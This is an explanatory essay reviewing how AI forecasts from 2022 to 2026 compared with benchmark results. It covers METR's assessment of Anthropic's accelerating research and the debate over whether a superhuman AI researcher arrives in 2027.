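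A real example is METR's test of Mythos, published in May 2026, about ten weeks after Anthropic began using the model internally. The result was already close to what LEAP's median expert had forecast for the end of the year. Someone inside Anthropic could have guessed in March that the panel's forecast would be too low. Outsiders had to wait for METR's result, but could then use it to compare Mythos with other companies' models.

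Evaluators with more access can study things that tests of a finished model can't measure. In its November report on Anthropic, for example, METR looked at how fast the company's research was moving. But companies still decide whether to let evaluators in and what to show them, and a result from Anthropic may not hold for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

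## How the forecasts compare with what happened in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can check forecasts of benchmark scores and contest results without access to an AI company. Enough of these short-range forecasts have now reached their target dates to compare the groups that made them. Superforecasters and experts mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, while AI 2027 somewhat overestimated it.

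### The 2022 tournament's first results

Among the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes, the biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probability that each group had given in 2022 to this result and to the scores AI reached on three benchmarks:

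| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

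Experts also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, but their forecasts there were less accurate, so they weren't better at forecasting technology in general. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a habit of expecting progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

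Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no connection with their views on long-term risk.

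Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This somewhat supports AI 2027's method of starting from a measured trend, at least for forecasts two or three years ahead.

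### LEAP's forecasts a year later

LEAP's panellists had a great advantage over the XPT's participants because they had used ChatGPT and its successors for years. Even so, AI has already passed some of the levels the panellists expected in 2030. The table combines forecasts from FRI's reports with Todd's figures for several of the outcomes. The forecasts are the median expert's unless the table lists another group.

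| Question | When FRI asked | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 2025, when it was 19% | 75% by the end of 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey (FRI), or 53% by the end of 2025 (Todd) |
| Longest 80% time horizon | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
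| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Not stated | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | August–September 2025 | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Apparent solution to one in September 2026; Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched at the end of 2024, when the best AI solved 2% of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write its hardest tier, says people expected AI to stay below 5% for years. Scores reached 10–25% within months. LEAP's experts knew about this early progress, and 23% of them expected AI to score at least 90% by the end of 2030, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter of the experts forecast 60% or less. The public's median forecast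 was 50%.

The rise to 94% overstates how much AI improved in 2026, because Epoch AI also corrected the test. According to a guide by the company Digital Applied (2026), an audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and scores rose across models after the correction. Of the roughly 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five. If every faulty problem had a wrong official answer, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57% on the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on that version.

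So the panel was forecasting a score of 75% on a test where that score may have been impossible. The 19% score that panellists saw in 2025 was also misleading, because on the same assumption it could have equalled as much as 33% of the sound problems. The experts still forecast much slower progress than occurred, but flaws in the benchmark caused some of the error.

Another worry about FrontierMath is that OpenAI paid for it and has all of the Tier 1–3 problems and most of the solutions. Epoch AI held back some solutions as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the Tier 1–3 problems in this held-back set and 52% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 55% of the held-back set and 25% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, so OpenAI's access probably doesn't explain much of the progress.

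FRI and Todd disagree about the score on LiveCodeBench Pro, perhaps only because the set has 15 problems. A score of 33% means five correct answers and 53% means eight, a difference of three problems. Both scores are well above the 14% (about two problems) that the median expert expected in 2026.

Todd's forecasts as a panellist were faster than most, but he explains why several were still too slow. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and AI stayed on the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that with steady progress on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects two more will therefore be far too low. He had predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026,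 and in October that seemed on track. If he is right, the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours will be little more than half the true figure.

The panellists underestimated how much AI would be used at work by the end of 2025, but they probably overestimated how fast its use would grow. Most expected AI to help with 4% of work by then, and the figure was 5.7%. FRI had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early draft of an economics paper, so they were forecasting a doubling in about a year. A later version of the paper gave a range of 1.6–6.6% for November 2024. From the midpoint of that range, 4.1%, the rise to 5.7% was about 40%.

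### Mathematical problems that AI solved early

The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and by 2025 people had solved one. AI appears to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. A proof of another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI.

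LEAP's median expert had given a 20% chance of at least one such result by 2030. If that chance is spread evenly from the survey to the end of 2030, it comes to about 4% for the first year, which is roughly when the Navier–Stokes result arrived. The Riemann proof followed two months later. The experts disagreed widely, and some forecast better than the median. A quarter of them had given a chance of 50% or more by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less.

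Other groups did worse. In December 2024 the median answer among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Even Todd gave it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

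By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

These results are the best evidence against the slower forecasters, but they are less direct evidence for AI 2027. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so AI can practise on them without waiting for people or experiments. At least one leading model has also advanced further in mathematics than in programming. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. It scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A superhuman coder (SC) depends on software engineering ability, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has to choose good experiments.

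### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter, invited people to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, so the analysis wasn't independent.

The 421 respondents came largely through the newsletter and posts on X, and most expected AGI soon. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Some respondents had strong records, including the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th.

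Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were as follows. The starting values include results from OpenAI's o3 model where the AI Digest added them.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
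| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters predicted the RE-Bench and FrontierMath scores well, underestimated the cybersecurity and computer-use scores, and overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score. Many reasoned that companies would train for SWE-bench Verified and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start rising, so the slower progress is a little puzzling. Epoch AI found that 87% of the benchmark's problems could be solved by at least one of the many models it had run, but no single model solved that many.

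The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the three companies' total at the end of the year was nearer $6.4 billion. That explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

The survey also covered OpenAI's official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own. But the respondents gave only a 30% chance of a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which OpenAI also raised. They had doubted that AI could give much useful help to people without specialist training. (OpenAI dropped its category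 for persuasion, so nobody could score that question.)

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on the benchmarks than people who expected them later. The later group's predictions were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### How AI 2027's authors graded the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, compared its predictions for 2025 with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives each quantity a pace multiplier, which is 1 if the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, the leading company in AI 2027 is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October, about six months after publication instead of two, so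 its multiplier would be well under 0.5.

Their overall grade was about 65% of the predicted pace. The main results varied a great deal:

| Quantity | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
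| Speedup of AI research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario had it at the start |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

The time horizon has two grades because the authors had published a graph with an error. AI's time horizon kept up with a typical run of their April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule, but it fell well below the curve on the graph. The grade for AI's help with research is low mostly because the authors later lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which meant the scenario had started from too high a level.

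The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories before averaging, and got results between 58% and 66%. Without the grouping, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered that a worse measure.

They found most of the scenario's descriptions for 2025 accurate. AI companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could book a trip or order food, but few people used them. Specialised coding agents did much better. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The scenario was less accurate about employees instructing AI through office chat programs such as Slack, a practice that didn't become especially common.

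In July 2026, with more data, the authors raised the overall grade to about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. By then, revenue had far exceeded the forecast in the scenario, which many readers had dismissed as hype. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

The authors graded their own predictions and made many judgement calls. They chose how to weight the categories and which time-horizon curve to use, and they estimated quantities that companies keep secret, such as training compute. But they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result, and they preferred the averaging method that gave them the lower grade. Todd, who had no part in the scenario, accepts their 70–90% figure and counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

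A grade below 100% also isn't a failure of the authors' median forecasts, because the scenario was faster than those. If progress all the way to an SC ran at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, each forecaster's April 2025 date would imply a different fraction:

| Date for a superhuman coder | Months after publication | Average pace compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027, in the scenario | 23 | 100% |
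| Mid-2028, for Kokotajlo | 38 | About 60% |
| Mid-2030, for Lifland | 62 | About 37% |
| November 2033, for FutureSearch | 103 | About 22% |

The measured pace is faster than all three medians required. FutureSearch's forecasters could still be right, because they expected the long delays to come after AI had saturated RE-Bench. The constant fraction is also a simplification. In AI 2027, AI speeds up its own development during 2027, so a shortfall in that effect would matter far more then than it did in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would make the dates later than a simple extrapolation of the 65% implies.

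### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. In early 2025, Todd expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, but he also argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Because people on both sides made the same prediction, its success doesn't favour the forecasters who expect slower progress.

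LEAP's forecasts about jobs will be a better test, but the first of them don't come due until the end of 2027. The median forecast was 2% growth in US white-collar jobs by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the experts expected a fall of more than 4%, and another quarter expected growth of more than 5%, close to the earlier trend.

Some forecasts were too fast. The AI Digest's respondents expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem as actually did. AI 2027 predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified and faster growth in company valuations than occurred. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may also be too high, although he thinks the result will fall within his range. He also thinks company leaders were a little too optimistic.

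The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, summarizes this pattern by saying that AI becomes more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The record for 2025 and 2026 fits the first half of his summary well. It fits the second half less well, because revenue grew faster than either side predicted, and customers don't usually pay tens of billions of dollars for products they don't find useful. But revenue can grow very quickly from a small base without showing up in national statistics.

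Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI's abilities well have been much less successful with politics, the economy and culture. In Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", most of the technical claims came true, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Nardo thinks that good technical forecasts came largely from extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, which doesn't work for elections or laws. If politics increasingly determines how fast companies may develop AI, a good record of forecasting benchmarks will become a weaker reason to trust someone's date for AGI.

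### Why many errors may count as one

Many forecasts were too slow, but many of the errors probably have the same cause. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on benchmarks closer to AI research, perhaps because they all reflect one general ability. A forecaster who underestimated that ability would be too low on every benchmark.

The XPT's four AI questions show how much this matters. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities each group gave to the actual results. The experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', so someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to have the better view of AI should then be more than 98% confident that the experts do. If all four results had one common cause, they would provide only about as much evidence as a single result. The experts gave each result between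 two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which would justify only about 70–80% confidence. The right level of confidence is probably somewhere in between.

Benchmark scores also can't resolve a disagreement about what the scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, could agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil thinks high scores are much weaker evidence that AI can do real work. That would explain why the AI Digest's respondents did about equally well whether they expected human-level machines before or after 2030. Similarly, a LEAP expert whose FrontierMath forecast was too low might have been right to expect a long delay between high scores and AGI.

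None of the long-range AGI dates has arrived yet. A forecast of 2050 can't be confirmed for more than two decades, though AGI could arrive early and prove it wrong at any time. The first date to arrive will be March 2027, when AI 2027 has its superhuman coder (SC) appear. If no SC appears by then, that will count against the scenario's schedule but only slightly against its authors' forecasts, since none of them had a median that early.

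## How AI 2027's authors changed their dates, and the objections to the latest change

AI 2027's authors have revised their forecasts five times since publishing the scenario. They pushed their dates back in May and December 2025, then brought them forward in April, August and November 2026. The changes are easy to misread because the authors also switched milestones, first from the superhuman coder (SC) to the less demanding automated coder (AC), and then to the more advanced superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

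| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date for an SAR moved at least a year earlier in the autumn of 2026, although the last two rows make the change look small. In August he had given an SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast more. In August he expected an AC in January 2030, and three months later he expected an SAR, which is a higher bar, in 2027.

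### Later dates in 2025

In May 2025, a month after AI 2027 came out, Lifland published corrected versions of its models, which moved their median dates for a superhuman coder 15 to 18 months later. His own forecast of 2030 had already allowed for mistakes in the models, so the correction brought their dates closer to his.

The December revision was much larger. With Lifland's median for every input, the old time-horizon model had put the arrival of an SC in January 2027 if doublings got shorter, or in September 2028 if they stayed the same length. The AI Futures Project's new model put it in December 2031, three to five years later.

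Little of the five-year change came from recent AI results. Three years came from giving AI a smaller role in its own development, which included fixing the nine-month coding error, and from counting the computing power that experiments need. Another year came from expecting companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. The last year came from new estimates of various inputs, the only part that drew on recent results. AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than Lifland expected, which accounted for about 0.6 years, or an eighth of the whole change. Even that estimate left out a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon.

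Kokotajlo followed the model somewhat reluctantly. He wrote that he still intuitively expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer, but that this intuition was probably wrong. He also had private information that favoured earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast within three months and expected to move it earlier. A forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should normally do so at once, so his published date of late 2029 was probably a little later than he believed.

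### How close the authors came to the slower forecasters

By the end of 2025, Lifland's forecast had moved close to FutureSearch's. His median for an AC was mid-2032. His model put the SC about a year after the AC, and adding that year to his own forecast gives mid-2033. FutureSearch's median for an SC, from April, was November 2033.

FutureSearch and Lifland had reached the same year for different reasons. FutureSearch expected long delays while AI learned to work without feedback and in large codebases. Lifland had changed his date mostly because he expected AI to speed up its own development less, and companies' resources to grow more slowly, than he had before. His new date was therefore only weak support for FutureSearch's reasoning.

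Kokotajlo's date for an AC was still more than two years earlier than Lifland's. Both men's forecasts were far earlier than those of the experts on FRI's panel, LEAP, who a few months later gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within three years, which suggests a date for superintelligence in the mid-2030s.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

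In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had said in December that he thought progress on benchmarks was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, and that he would move his dates earlier if it didn't. In January, METR's revised measurements showed time horizons growing about tenfold a year.

In August, the authors made a smaller change to their dates and used a new method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they had been looking for an alternative to time horizons because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need. They turned to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

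The simplest version of the method assumes that the extra speed, meaning the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an AC arrives when the uplift reaches 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an AC in May 2028.

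The date depends less on today's uplift than one might expect. A METR study in February found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2, which means AI makes programmers 20% faster, would give May 2029. Starting from 4, or 300% faster, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, would give the autumn of 2027, about 20 months earlier. Raising the doubling time from five months to ten would move the date by about as much.

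The authors also tried setting the requirement for an AC from companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the three methods differ in only one part of the model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate forecasts would be.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

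METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason for the November revision. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its AI models.

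METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The result depends heavily on how METR analysed it:

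| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the older scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration did not occur.

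The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck to progress accelerating further over the next year.

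Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that METR's reasons for crediting AI were among the redactions. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw all of it were unsure.

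There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, though Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue this. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July.

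### How a doubling became a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report. They said they had hurried because the topic was urgent, and that they might have made modelling errors. They thought it very unlikely that any such errors would undermine their main conclusions.

They estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its past pace. METR's estimate of 1.9 gives about the same figure, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Using 1.3 or 3 instead, the values that would not have surprised METR, gives about 1.2 or 2.6.

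A speedup of 1.7 was a great surprise. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three authors' versions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Lifland and colleagues, AI's contribution had been behind the AI 2027 scenario at the end of 2025 but was now five months ahead of it, while most other quantities were still behind.

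AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than 1.7 times, because their work is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra worked through the case of a full doubling:

1. AI's overall ability depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain from researchers' work is only the square root of their speedup. Researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast.
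3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speedup may have to be about ten.

Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about 12 in informal polls, and Cotra thought that this lined up surprisingly well with her estimate.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI can choose experiments as well as an SAR | July or September 2027 |
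| Extend the growth in staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research for each point gained on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
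| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Project's full model in which AI's speedup was 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Anthropic had started to publish data on how much of its AI research AI carries out, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Todd extrapolated from this data too, and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

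The dates agree fairly well, but most of them come from Anthropic's data or from METR's interpretation of it. If AI's contribution is smaller than METR guessed, several of the dates will be too early. The staff reports may also be too optimistic. But the straight-line methods leave out any further speedup from automation, which could make their dates too late.

The February date deserves the least weight. A speedup of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model, so requiring it left the authors with a small and unusual set of runs. In the typical run they kept, AI could already choose experiments as well as a median researcher by September 2026. That fits badly with Redwood Research's trials earlier in the year, in which AI was bad at finding good research ideas. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They looked for errors in their model but could not reach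 a strong conclusion.

They forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

### Tadepalli's objections

The most detailed reply was Karthik Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had first written an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but by 22 November he was less comfortable with that position.

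He argued that a faster pace of AI research is not evidence that AI will soon be better than experts at everything else. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI could automate AI research. They doubt the step from SAR to TED-AI, which may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR did not study that step. The AI Futures Project had called its model's conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

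Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues instead that a company with an SAR could use it to build better AI and so would soon have a TED-AI. This answers Tadepalli's point if the remaining obstacles are research problems, such as learning from less data, but not if getting the data requires a two-year medical trial. Tadepalli's point therefore counts against the 35% to 65% for TED-AI, but not against the forecast of an SAR in 2027.

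Tadepalli next objected that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Using a model by Greenblatt, he calculated that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. He thought Anthropic had almost certainly expanded its experimental compute, since a company has good reason to give researchers more computing power when they can test more ideas.

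A week later, Tadepalli (2026) developed the argument in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In Greenblatt's model, progress on software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers' labour four times as productive, and the company responds by giving them four times the compute, progress becomes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast, and 55% of the speedup is attributable to AI. Applied to METR's 80%, this split attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, with the other 20% still unexplained.

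The calculation assumes that extra compute always costs the same, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. In *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Barlark found that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He also suggested that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute because only AI had made it worth buying.

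For forecasting, whether companies can keep adding compute matters more than what caused the acceleration. A company can move chips to experiments from training or serving customers, but eventually it has to buy more. METR foresaw no serious shortage of experimental compute over the next twelve months, which covers most of 2027. So this objection is a better reason to doubt that acceleration will continue into 2028 or 2029 than to doubt an SAR in 2027.

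### Whether researchers really work ten times as fast

Tadepalli and Cotra did similar calculations and drew opposite conclusions. Cotra calculated that a doubling required a speedup of about 10, and took the staff's reports of a speedup of 12 as support. Tadepalli thought such a speedup was too large to believe, and concluded that something else must explain much of the doubling.

In his earlier explainer he had found that a sevenfold speedup for researchers would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He now calculated that if the speedup were sevenfold, Anthropic should be willing to fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, rather than give up its best AI models. He suspected that its researchers would disagree.

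OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, both answers imply a speedup of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The survey excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may be getting less from its models than Anthropic is. Tadepalli expected the true speedup to be slightly higher.

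Staff could easily report a speedup like 12 times when their work overall had sped up much less. The polls asked them to react with an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thought it would have taken a working week without AI. He might have reported a fivefold speedup, although most of his work had sped up far less. He also doubted that people who say "12 times" would say the equivalent, "1,100% more productive". METR gave the polls little weight, and METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May for its small sample and its framing.

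Trade-off questions like OpenAI's are probably more reliable, because people have to think about what they would lose. If so, researchers' true speedup is well below tenfold, and either AI accounts for less than 80% of the acceleration or the acceleration is less than twofold.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's faster pace

Tadepalli also pointed to Google DeepMind, which he had stopped counting as a leading company. Its Gemini 4 models then did very well on benchmarks, even though its reported results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If having the best internal AI were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only public models, and Tadepalli accepted that DeepMind might still be behind internally.

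A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous AI blogger, offered a simpler explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reasoning training, which trains models to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI agents had caused a second speedup on top of the first, the best models overall should now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

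Epoch AI's own analysis gives this idea some support. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 also fits the idea. But METR, using evidence that the blogger couldn't see, judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Anthropic could keep up its faster pace under any of these explanations. If a new kind of training permanently doubled the company's pace, a straight-line projection still puts an SAR in the second half of 2027, provided the authors are right about how far away an SAR is. The sceptics instead weaken the case for expecting progress to speed up further, which is how the full model arrives at February. METR's lower range of estimates is a bigger problem for the straight-line projection, because at 1.1 or 1.4 times the old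 pace, an SAR would arrive noticeably later.

### Who else changed their forecasts

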